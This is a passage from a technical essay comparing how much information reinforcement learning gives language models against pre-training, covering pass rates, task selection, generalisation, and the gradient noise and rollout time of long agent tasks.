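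| Rollout length | Bits from pre-training on as many tokens | Pre-training's advantage per FLOP | Pre-training's advantage per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 30,000 | 40,000 times | 80,000–280,000 times |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 3 million | 4 million times | 8–28 million times |

An agent that rereads its context can raise the ratio. The agent in *Divergent Paths* used about 54N for each token it trained on. At that rate, the advantage per FLOP for a rollout of a million generated tokens would be 27 million. But if late pre-training provides only 0.1 bits per token, every ratio in the table falls thirtyfold. The advantage per FLOP would then be about 1,300 for the shorter rollout and 130,000 for the longer one, within the range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 that Ord gives.

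DeepSeek's disclosures make it possible to estimate this for a real model. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts provided at most 5.3 million bits, as Thinking Machines point out, which is less than a megabyte. Its base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 44 trillion bits at 3 bits per token. Pre-training thus offered about 8 million times as much information and used roughly 170 times the FLOP, if rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens. That is about 50,000 times as much information per FLOP.

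Ord stresses that he is comparing ceilings. A model may learn less than the text or the reward offers, so the method with the higher ceiling need not teach more. But his argument needs only a weak claim about pre-training. If pre-training taught as little per token as the ceiling on million-token rollouts, GPT-4 would have learned at most 10 million bits from its 10 trillion tokens. That is about 1.2 megabytes, or the plain text of two novels, and GPT-4 clearly knows more than that. The ratio may be much smaller than the table suggests, but it is hard to see how pre-training's advantage could disappear for rollouts of this length. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts the count and disputes only what follows from it, which depends on whether bits measure learning.

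### Why low pass rates make it worse

The table also assumes a pass rate of 50%, which flatters RL. Patel writes the information per FLOP as a product:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

Long rollouts reduce the number of samples per FLOP, and Patel adds that hard tasks also reduce the bits per sample. At a pass rate of 1%, a rollout provides 0.08 bits, and pre-training's advantage per FLOP over a 10,000-token rollout grows from 40,000 times to about 500,000 times. At a pass rate of 0.1%, the advantage is about 3.5 million times.

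Patel plots bits per sample against the logarithm of the pass rate, reasoning that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes the same compute. On this plot, RL compares well with pre-training only in a thin strip at the right. The logarithmic scale exaggerates how thin the strip is. Scaling laws describe loss rather than pass rates, and raising a pass rate from 90% to 99% may take a great deal of compute, though it covers almost no distance on the plot.

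The plot also errs in RL's favour by showing it ahead of supervised learning at pass rates above 50%. Being told the right answer always provides at least as much information as being told whether a guess was right. If a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, being told the right one provides 1.5 bits on average, while guessing and being told whether the guess was right provides 0.9. Neither flaw affects Patel's point about low pass rates.

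Low pass rates also make training erratic. At a pass rate of 0.1%, roughly one in 63 groups of 16 attempts contains a success. The other groups contribute nothing, so the model gets no signal for long stretches and then a large update based on a single example. *POPE* (2026) reports that training stalls when the chance of even one success in a group is close to zero, and that neither larger batches nor longer runs fix this.

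RL therefore gets the most signal from tasks in a middle band of pass rates. The band is fairly wide under GRPO. Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026), in *ThinkPrior*, show that every group with mixed results has the same sum of squared advantages, whether one rollout in it succeeded or half of them did. What varies with difficulty is the chance of getting a mixed group at all, which for G rollouts is

1 − p^G − (1−p)^G

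With eight rollouts, this chance is 99.2% at a pass rate of 50%, 83% at 20%, 34% at 5% and 8% at 1%. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) derives a limit on the gradient's size that is proportional to √(p(1−p)), where p is the pass rate. This limit is highest at a pass rate of 50% and is still 80% of its maximum at 20%, so a developer who aims for 50% and gets 20% loses little. At 1%, the limit is 20% of its maximum.

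### Choosing tasks near a 50% pass rate

Developers can recover much of this lost signal by choosing which tasks to train on. Moving from tasks with a 0.1% pass rate to tasks with a 50% pass rate increases the bits per rollout almost ninetyfold. This doesn't shorten the rollouts, so the ratios in the table remain even with perfect task selection.

Training on a typical pool of tasks wastes many rollouts. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, had a model with 1.7 billion weights answer each of 37,970 mathematics problems eight times. The model never solved 34% of them and always solved 17%, so about half of the groups would have taught it nothing. During training on randomly chosen problems, increasing the group size from eight rollouts to 32 only reduced the share of wasted groups from 48% to 31%.

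The pass rate of a task depends on the model, so measuring it takes compute. The simplest method is to generate rollouts first and select from them afterwards. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose rollouts all get the same result and keeps generating until it has a full batch. In a test by Sha and colleagues, it generated 8,256 rollouts to train on 3,840. Of the rest, 3,325 belonged to uniform groups and about 1,090 were usable but not needed. Koyluoglu also found that DAPO generated about twice as many rollouts as it used.

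Generating twice as many rollouts raises the total FLOP by only about a quarter, because the discarded rollouts never reach the training step, which takes more compute. Training time rises by more, since generation is the slow part, and the FLOP rise much more for agents, which use most of their FLOP on generation. The total also grows quickly when usable tasks are scarce. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which describes RL for writing database queries, draws twelve times as many candidate tasks as it needs and generates 16 rollouts for each. By the same count, that takes nearly four times the FLOP of training without selection.

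Measuring every task before training avoids these discards but can use even more compute. Koyluoglu's method, the Thompson-sampled curriculum, sorts problems into nine bins by how often the untrained model solves them. During training, it tracks which bins currently produce mixed results and draws mostly from those. It generates no extra rollouts during the run, but sorting the pool beforehand took about 304,000, while the main training runs used only 4,000 to 32,000. That would be hard to justify for a single short run, but it makes more sense for a developer who reuses the measurements across many experiments, or whose run is as long as R1-Zero's, where 304,000 rollouts would add about 6%.

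Some methods estimate a task's usefulness with less compute. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) uses a few trial rollouts to decide whether a task is worth a full group. It keeps more of the hard tasks than of the easy ones, because training moves tasks the model rarely solves into the useful band and moves tasks it nearly always solves out of it. Sha and colleagues had a smaller model attempt the problems first. That took 4,000 responses and saved about 875 rollouts per training run when combined with DAPO, so it reduces total compute only after several runs, or somewhat sooner because the smaller model takes less compute to run.

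Mahrooghi and colleagues trained a small model to predict, from a question's text alone, how mixed the results would be. The predictor occupied one of their eight GPUs. Across five models and a pool of over 3 million problems, selection with this predictor matched the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO in 28–64% fewer steps. This is the strongest evidence here that selection can save at least as much compute as it uses, since both methods had the same hardware.

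The accuracy gains are much smaller than one might expect from the bit count alone. In Koyluoglu's main comparison, random selection raised accuracy on unseen problems from 37.5% to at most 41.6%, and the curriculum raised it to at most 42.9%. Avoiding wasted groups is evidently only part of good selection. Across ten ways of dividing a batch into problems and rollouts, the share of wasted groups that the curriculum removed did not correlate with its gain in accuracy. In one set-up it removed 96% of them and gained 0.9 points, and in another it removed 57% and gained 2.1. The variety of difficulty within a batch predicted the gain far better, although increasing that variety directly helped less than one would expect from the correlation.

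Training only on medium-difficulty problems is not always best. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) compared this approach with training on problems that became harder in stages, using grade-school mathematics. Medium-difficulty problems alone gave an accuracy of 64.5%. Moving on to moderately harder problems gave 65.9%, but going one stage further lowered accuracy to 64.1%. The differences are small and come from three runs each. They fit the results in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), where training on medium-difficulty problems beat training on the full set by 0.5 to 1 point in three settings, while training only on the hardest problems lowered scores by 1 to 11 points.

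The best pass rate also depends on what the developer wants. With Koyluoglu's curriculum, the model solved 15.1% of problems in all 16 attempts, compared with 14.2% with random selection, but the share it solved at least once did not increase. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) attributes a similar pattern to models learning easy tasks faster. Early improvement on these tasks raises the score for a single attempt but adds little to the chance of success over many attempts, because the model would have solved them within a few tries anyway. To widen the range of problems a model can solve at all, a developer has to give more weight to hard tasks and accept fewer bits per rollout.

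## Whether fewer bits means less learning

Ord's count shows that a long rollout provides far less information than pre-training would with the same compute. To conclude that the model also learns less, one has to assume that a bit from a reward is worth about as much as a bit from a web page, and that learning depends mainly on how much information comes in. Both assumptions are open to doubt.

### How relevant each bit is

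Much of the information in web text concerns wording and trivia. Ord concedes in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that the exact phrasing of a hasty forum comment has very little value, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful for the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* bases its defence of RL on this point. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting every token and only incidentally helps it finish tasks, whereas RL trains it directly to succeed. Patel adds in *bits per sample* that even text explaining how to do a task lacks the thinking behind it, including how to notice and correct mistakes.

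A 10,000-fold gap would cancel out if only one bit in 10,000 of the text were relevant to the task. At 3 bits per token, that is one useful bit in about 3,300 tokens, roughly the length of a magazine article. A 1,000,000-fold gap would cancel out if there were only one useful bit in 333,000 tokens, the length of two to three novels.

The smaller gap could plausibly disappear in this way. Suppose that one document in a hundred contains mathematics, and that one bit in a hundred within those documents concerns how to solve problems rather than names, notation and phrasing. Then one bit in 10,000 would be relevant to competition mathematics. These shares are invented, but not absurd. The larger gap would disappear only if the relevant share were a hundred times smaller, which is hard to believe for a subject like programming, since the web has so much code and discussion of code. The calculation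 also treats everything outside one task as worthless, but a fact about the Ming dynasty that doesn't help a model write programs is still useful if the model has to answer questions on any subject.

Developers can also choose more relevant text. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on two copies of the same base model, which has 14 billion weights. In RL, the model made about 1.6 million attempts at mathematics problems. In fine-tuning, it trained on about 60,000 texts, drawn from 40,000 solutions that a stronger model had written. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 14.3% to 33.1% with RL and to 63.0% with fine-tuning. Relevant text with a correction at every token therefore taught the model more mathematics than RL did, with far fewer training examples. However, fine-tuning lowered the model's score on a programming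 test from 29.4% to 18.8%, while RL raised it to 35.3%. This kind of fine-tuning also requires a stronger model to write the solutions, which the developer of the strongest available model does not have.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* compares RL with repeated fine-tuning on the model's own successful rollouts. RL does better, even though fine-tuning provides a target for every token. This is weaker evidence for relevance than it seems, because fine-tuning on those rollouts adds no information about the task beyond the rewards that selected them, and it ignores the failures.

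The relevance of RL's bits also doesn't help a model that never succeeds. Patel replies to the relevance argument that RL's valuable bits become available only once the pass rate is reasonably high. The post agrees that RL could not teach a model language from scratch. Both therefore rely on pre-training to teach the model most of what it needs before RL begins.

### How much RL writes into the weights

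If the base model can already do most of what a task requires, RL may only have to make some behaviours more common than others, which takes few bits. Picking one of a thousand equally likely strategies takes about 10 bits, however much knowledge the strategy draws on.

Cheng and colleagues looked for this kind of selection in the model they had trained on mathematics. They sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after RL, and had a language model group the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the answers after RL used a method that did not appear in any of the 16 answers to the same question before RL. Some of these methods may be new, but 16 samples can easily miss a method that the base model rarely uses.

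Researchers can also test the idea by restricting how much training can change the model. In the LoRA experiments by Thinking Machines, add-ons with 3 million weights matched full RL training. The researchers found the same with a second 8-billion-weight model and a larger, harder set of mathematics problems. Add-ons of different sizes learned at almost the same rate as full training, and with both methods the model began to backtrack and check its own work.

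Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) shrank the add-on much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Each trainable number adjusts the strength of a fixed random pattern built from directions already prominent in the model's matrices. Layers can share these numbers, so a whole model can have as few as one trainable number. With 13 numbers (26 bytes), RL on 7,500 grade-school problems raised a Qwen model of about 7 billion weights from 76% to 91% on unseen problems, while supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached 83%. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95% and fine-tuning reached 84%.

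The rewards in that RL run could have provided up to 90,000 bits, but the add-on had room for only 208, so the improvement must have fitted into those 208 bits. The size of the improvement is less clear, because a table in the same work lists the untrained model at 88.2% on this test, which would reduce the gain to about 3 points. The results across six mathematics tests, most of them harder, are more convincing. Training 13 numbers raised average accuracy from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from full training, and training 196 numbers achieved 87% of that gain.

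The result depends heavily on the base model. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trainable numbers, and needed about 500 to reach 85% on the grade-school problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training, and that RL may mostly have changed the model's style, for example by making it write longer answers. If so, a tiny add-on could be enough because Qwen had little left to learn after pre-training.

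Counting changed weights is a less reliable way to measure how much information RL stores in a model. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after training. RL had left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights effectively unchanged, including 86% in R1-Zero, while supervised fine-tuning had left only 6–15% unchanged. This doesn't show that RL stores very little, because the number of changed weights evidently isn't a measure of information. R1-Zero has hundreds of billions of weights, so 14% of them is tens of billions of numbers, yet its rewards provided at most 5.3 million bits.

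Rounding also causes much of the pattern. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights have a non-zero gradient at each step of RL. But the usual 16-bit format can't represent a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight, and RL takes such small steps that most changes fall below this. They cite an earlier finding that the pattern disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) agrees that rounding exaggerates the pattern, but argues that rounding doesn't determine where RL makes its larger changes, which tend to avoid the most important directions in the pre-trained matrices. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of unchanged weights also falls as RL continues, so short runs may understate how much a long run changes the weights.

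RL on a single problem is the most extreme test of how little information a model needs. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights repeatedly on one problem. The model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems.

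Another problem that worked well asked for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The expected answer was 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. The base model already gave 12.8 in 6.3% of its attempts, so learning that this was the expected answer gave it only about 4 bits of information. The rest of the run added computation but no further information about the task, since anyone with the base model, the training code, the random seeds and that answer could in principle reproduce the run. Similarly, a program can become superhuman at Go by playing against itself, starting with little more than the rules.

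These results undermine the inference that a model learns little from RL because it receives few bits, but they don't show that RL uses compute efficiently. Each training step took 1,024 rollouts, and scores on other problems were still improving after about 1.6 million rollouts on the sail problem.

Some of the learning was also shallow. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gain, whether the model trained on one problem or 1,209, to the model learning to present its answers in the right format. When they removed the reward for correct answers and kept only a term that encouraged more varied output, the model still gained 27.4 points on MATH500, nearly three-quarters as much as it gained from the best single problem. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that one-example training works only when the model is already well suited to the task, and that it barely helps on difficult logic problems.

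The evidence for selection is therefore good, but it comes from small models and mostly from mathematics. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* concludes that RL can move a model only a short distance, though very precisely. The post uses this to explain the growth of mid-training, which is further next-token training on text that resembles the behaviour a developer wants. Mid-training shortens the distance that RL has to cover, so the success of an RL run is partly due to the stages before it.

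### What one reward can teach at once

A reward adjusts the probability of every decision in a rollout, so a batch of rollouts tests many habits at once. Suppose a model checks its answer in half of its rollouts, and checking raises the pass rate from 45% to 55%. After n rollouts, the measured difference in pass rate between those with and without checking has a random error of about 1/√n. With 100 rollouts, the error is 10 points, as large as the effect. With the 512 rollouts in one R1-Zero training step, it is 4.4 points, so the benefit of checking would usually be visible in a single step. The same 512 rollouts also test whether it helps to restate the question or try a simple case first. This may be why RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps.

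By the same arithmetic, RL is slow to pick up small effects. A habit that adds one percentage point to the pass rate needs 10,000 rollouts before its effect equals the random error. Rare choices are harder still to learn, because a fact that comes up in one rollout in a thousand will usually appear once or not at all in a batch of 512. RL is therefore well suited to reinforcing common habits with large effects but poorly suited to teaching thousands of separate facts. Each pass-or-fail reward still provides at most one bit, even when RL adjusts many decisions at once.

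Training on many tasks helps separate useful habits from accidental ones, because the accidental ones tend to cancel out when averaged across a batch. Morris and colleagues use this to explain why RL can work with such small add-ons. In supervised fine-tuning, a demonstration comes with no reward to show which parts of it mattered, so the model has to learn the demonstration's incidental wording along with its method.

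The RL signal is clean only on average, though. A single batch may push the model in a poor direction, because luck affects which rollouts succeed. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes a reward as pure signal in its main text, but a footnote adds that the signal may vary a great deal from sample to sample. Whether this variation is worse than the noise from irrelevant tokens in pre-training probably depends on the stage of training and the quality of the data. The signal-to-noise argument explains how RL can quickly improve common habits, but it doesn't establish that RL is more efficient in general.

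### Whether the gains spread to other tasks

Ord's own explanation for RL's success is that it teaches deeply but narrowly. DeepMind's early game-playing programs became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pre-training covers thousands of subjects that nobody set out to teach, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised even their developers. Ord expects fewer such surprises as training relies more on RL. Gains in mathematics and programming are consistent with this hypothesis, because companies chose those subjects for training.

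*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts that RL doesn't generalise far, but argues that pre-training doesn't either and only seems to because its text covers so much. On this view, a developer could broaden RL by adding more kinds of task.

Experiments with agents give some evidence that RL gains spread to tasks the model hasn't practised. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, trained an 8-billion-weight model to do tasks on a computer's command line. They divided the tasks into eight domains. Training on four domains gave about the same overall result as training on all eight. Training on only two, debugging and system administration, gave a weaker overall result, but the model still improved on data processing and numerical tasks, which it hadn't practised.

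They propose that RL changes general working habits, so that the model makes better use of skills it already has. The frequency of each of 60 skills changed little during RL. A simple classifier that used only habits, such as repeating a failed command, ranked a solved task above an unsolved one 64% of the time before RL and 74% after. A classifier based on which skills appeared did little better than chance at either point. These are correlations, and one proved misleading. Rewarding the agent for checking its work made it check more often without improving its results, whereas penalising repetition did improve them.

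How broadly RL improved a model also depended on its earlier training. Yao and colleagues compared two sets of 13,600 demonstrations, one narrow and one varied. Models fine-tuned on each set performed about equally well before RL, but after RL the model trained on varied demonstrations was clearly ahead. RL may have spread the gains only as far as the model's existing skills allowed.

Transfer across more distant subjects is less predictable. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen base model and a Gemma model that could already follow instructions on the same mathematics problems. Qwen improved on eight of 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, and Gemma improved on four. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14. The table shows six of the benchmarks.

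| Benchmark | Qwen, before and after | Gemma, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4% to 35.3% | 30.5% to 30.8% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0% to 23.6% | 24.4% to 21.0% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% to 66.1% | 69.3% to 65.0% |
| ToolUse (choosing and using tools) | 30.9% to 22.7% | 43.3% to 52.6% |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 11.8% to 53.6% | 52.3% to 78.6% |
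| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2% to 59.6% | 69.3% to 68.1% |

Some of these changes probably have little to do with reasoning. Qwen's jump on CoQA, for instance, may mean only that it learned to answer in the expected form. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 in mathematics had a more striking effect. After the same number of training steps, Qwen's accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 46.2%, compared with 33.1% when it trained on mathematics alone, so practice in programming seems to have helped with mathematics.

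The kind of reward also matters. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that RL on chat prompts, scored by a model that predicts human preferences, improved mathematics nearly as much as RL on mathematics problems did. Rewards from automatic checks helped open-ended writing much less. If chat practice can replace mathematics practice, RL probably drew out mathematical ability the base model already had. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) found that after RL on a single kind of application, scores were stable or slightly better in other areas, such as code editing, mathematics and long documents.

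Other experiments with agents had results closer to DeepMind's with Atari. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained agents in environments that included household tasks, online shopping and a box-pushing puzzle. Success rose in the environment used for training but often fell in the others. *Gym-V* (2026) found that training on varied single-turn visual puzzles transferred fairly widely, while training on geometry transferred least and lowered some other scores. Transfer between games with many turns was weaker and more fragile, partly because an agent could learn a default strategy that suited one game and failed in another.

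The evidence favours a weaker version of Ord's hypothesis. RL on language models often helps with untrained tasks, especially when they call for the same habits and the model already has the necessary skills, but it can also do harm. Beren Millidge, who wrote *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, was more optimistic in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He said that RL already generalises in practice, and he thought it less likely that models would excel only at whatever developers turn into a benchmark or training task. None of these experiments tests Ord's comparison directly. A direct test would give the same extra compute to pre-training and to RL, then compare the two models on tasks that neither the developers nor the training data had targeted.

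## What changes as tasks get longer

Longer tasks affect RL in four ways. Each reward takes more tokens to produce. The gradient gets noisier because a single score covers more steps. The pass rate tends to fall because the model has more chances to go wrong. Each rollout also takes longer to finish, however many chips the developer uses. Ord's count of bits covers the extra tokens, and Patel's version adds the pass rate, but neither includes the noise or the longer rollout time. All four effects matter much less if a model can learn to do long tasks by practising short ones.

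### How long agent tasks have become

Agents now get far more tokens per task than in 2025, when METR allowed o3 about 16 million, including everything the model read. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Adamczewski, Owen and Rein, a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 solved one of these tasks in 14 hours for $251, while a person would need between 2 and 17 weeks. A run on one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*.

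Other evaluations fall between these extremes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether agents can break into simulated networks. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), one exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours could not be completed by any model with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI has allowed up to 100 million tokens and expects models would do better still with more. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analyses an AI research task on which a group of agents generated almost 13 million tokens.

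An agent rereads its context at every step, so rereading usually makes up much of a large token count. If one token in 16 is new writing, as Ord guessed for o3, an agent that used a billion tokens would write about 60 million. If the task were graded only as pass or fail, RL would get at most one bit of information from those 60 million tokens.

An agent's token use rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would need for the same task. AISI fitted a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0 to software and cyber tasks, so a task that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent five to ten times as many tokens. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures rise much faster than the fitted law, which predicts at most a 40-fold increase between an hour and a 40-hour week. The fit is probably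 the better guide, though it may not hold for the longest tasks.

METR updated its estimates in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also warned that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that the strongest models can now finish tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. Ordinary work is less tidy than a benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths inferred from general benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the inferred lengths were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. The benchmark lengths may still be more relevant to RL, because training tasks, like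 benchmark tasks, need an automatic check.

All of these are lengths of tests. The longest training rollouts that developers have described process about a million tokens.

### How noise grows with the number of steps

The extra tokens also make each reward harder to interpret. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, explain why, starting from the simplest form of the policy gradient. For one rollout of T tokens, the update is

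g = R · S, where S = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T

R is the reward, and sₜ is the direction that makes token t more likely. Averaged over the choices the model might make at that point, sₜ is zero, because making one token more likely makes others less likely. The terms are also uncorrelated with one another, so their sum behaves like a random walk. If each term has a typical size of σ, then

average of ‖S‖² = T · σ²

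and the typical size of S is σ√T. Because a single reward multiplies the whole sum, the noise in the update grows at the same rate.

A rollout of 1,000,000 tokens is 100 times as long as one of 10,000, so its gradient has about ten times as much noise. If the outcome depends on the same few decisions in both cases, the useful part of the gradient stays the same size, and averaging the noise back down takes 100 times as many rollouts. Each rollout is also 100 times as long, so learning takes 10,000 times as many tokens. In this case, the number of tokens needed grows with the square of the rollout's length.

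That is a pessimistic case, because a habit such as running the tests after every edit comes up throughout a long rollout, and each occurrence moves the weights in a similar direction. The useful part of the gradient then grows too, at best as fast as the noise. Measuring how much one habit raises the pass rate also takes no more rollouts than before, since the error depends on the number of rollouts and not on their length. But all tokens update the same weights, so noise from the irrelevant ones interferes with whatever the model is learning. Dividing each rollout's update by its length, as the K2 Team does, doesn't solve this, because it shrinks the useful part as much as the noise.

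Noisy gradients can ruin a training run. When Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on reasoning problems, it improved for hundreds of steps before the gradient suddenly surged and its mathematics score fell. They attribute such collapses to high gradient variance. The problems were much shorter than a day of agent work, so the claim that longer tasks make collapse more likely rests mainly on the derivation.

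Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, removes some of the noise but works less well for agents. After 50 steps of the same software task, one agent may have nearly finished while another has broken the program, yet GRPO compares both with the same average. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) shows that this mismatch weakens the method on long tasks. It also states that the variance in the final reward following a given action can grow exponentially with the horizon. The variance of a pass-or-fail reward can't keep growing this way because it never exceeds 0.25, but the noise can still grow exponentially relative to the average reward if the pass rate shrinks exponentially.

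Better averages recover part of the loss. Li and colleagues adjust the average at each token according to how much gradient each rollout has accumulated so far. With groups of four, they matched the results of ordinary groups of 32 while using over 65% fewer tokens. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, weights its averages by rollout length. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that this significantly stabilised training. With both methods, one reward still covers the whole rollout.

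### How errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability q, and any mistake fails the task, it completes an n-step task with probability qⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time passes a 100-step task 37% of the time. Such a task suits RL well because each rollout provides 0.95 bits. A 500-step task provides only 0.06 bits per rollout, and each rollout is five times as long, so the information per step is about 80 times lower. At that length, only one in ten groups of 16 rollouts contains a success.

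A small model can choose the right action at many individual steps and still complete few whole tasks. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), an untrained model with 1.7 billion weights chose the right action 36–43% of the time, but it completed only two of 20 tasks at the shortest of three lengths and none at the two longer ones.

However, the formula underestimates how often capable agents succeed, because they can notice mistakes and fix them. A model that makes an error in 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten errors is effectively 99.9% reliable per step, which raises its success rate over 500 steps from 0.7% to 61%. Agents can also learn to take fewer steps. On a coding benchmark, Cognition's SWE-1.7 took 127 steps on average, while SWE-2 at its medium setting took 53 and scored higher. With 99% reliability per step and no repairs, that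 reduction would raise the success rate from 28% to 59%.

Data from METR also conflict with the assumption that the risk of error is the same at every step. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so it should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert that long. METR normally runs each task six times. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task near the horizon had a 50% pass rate, all six runs would agree on only about 3% of tasks, instead of about two-thirds. GPT-5's success evidently depends more on what a task requires than on random slips.

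Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and those that take 30, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. If the risk of failure had been a constant 2% per minute, success would have dropped from 94% on 3-minute tasks to 55% on 30-minute tasks.

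Falling pass rates are therefore the most avoidable of the four effects. A developer can wait until a model is good enough at tasks of a given length before training on them, and choose tasks that it solves only some of the time. This doesn't shorten the rollouts, and it leaves out tasks far beyond the model's current ability. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) found that on extremely hard mathematics problems, training with a single reward at the end produced no progress, while training with rewards for parts of the solution did.

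### Waiting for rollouts to finish

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman, who warned that a model would improve slowly if it trained on month-long projects and got a single bit from each. This exaggerates the problem, because agents work faster than people and a developer can run thousands of rollouts at once, collecting a reward from each. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. If Opus 4.7's speed on the MirrorCode task is typical, it would take between 3.5 and 30 hours to do a month of human work.

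A developer can't run updates in parallel if each builds on the one before. R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates in a little over eight days, or about one a minute. If every update had to wait for a 14-hour rollout, the same number would take almost 17 years. Generating rollouts and training at the same time reduces the wait, but only to a degree. The K2 Team's limit on outdated rollouts, for instance, allows about five updates in the time one rollout takes. The table shows how many updates fit into 90 days, ignoring the time spent on training.

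| Time per rollout | Waiting for each batch | Rollouts up to five updates old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2,160 | 10,800 |
| 14 hours | 154 | 771 |
| 7 days | 12 | 64 |
| 19 days | 4 | 23 |

More chips allow larger batches, which make each update less noisy. RL can achieve a good deal in few updates, so 154 large updates might teach a model a lot. But a larger batch only measures more precisely how the current model behaves. The model can't discover what to do after fixing a certain kind of bug until it has learned to fix that kind of bug.

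Faster generation shortens the wait, and Cognition trained a small draft model alongside SWE-2 to provide it. In this technique, the draft model usually proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Splitting a model across more chips can also speed up a single rollout, though the chips spend more time exchanging results. Neither method speeds up the agent's tools, such as a compiler or a long test suite.

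Long rollouts also make each batch expensive. Opus 4.7's successful MirrorCode attempt cost $251. At that price, a batch of 512 attempts for a single update would cost about $129,000, not including the training itself. A company pays less than its customers do to run its own model, but it would still need many such batches.

### Whether a model must practise at full length

These estimates all assume that a model can learn long tasks only from equally long rollouts. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) argues that this was probably true of early reasoning models but is no longer true of some recent ones.

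A model whose rollouts during RL never exceeded 100,000 tokens may benefit from longer reasoning only up to that length, so that allowing it a million tokens adds nothing. Tillman believes o1 and R1 were like this. Alternatively, the model's performance may keep improving well beyond 100,000 tokens, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

Tillman measures from a threshold N, chosen so that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that each used N or less. This keeps one unusually long rollout from distorting the comparison. A model's ceiling is the multiple of N at which more compute stops helping. Its slope compares the gains beyond N with the earlier trend, so a slope of 0.5 means that performance rises half as fast as that trend predicts. Tillman thinks that companies began to master compute extrapolation only within the last year, and perhaps only in some subjects, but that many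 ceilings may already be extremely high.

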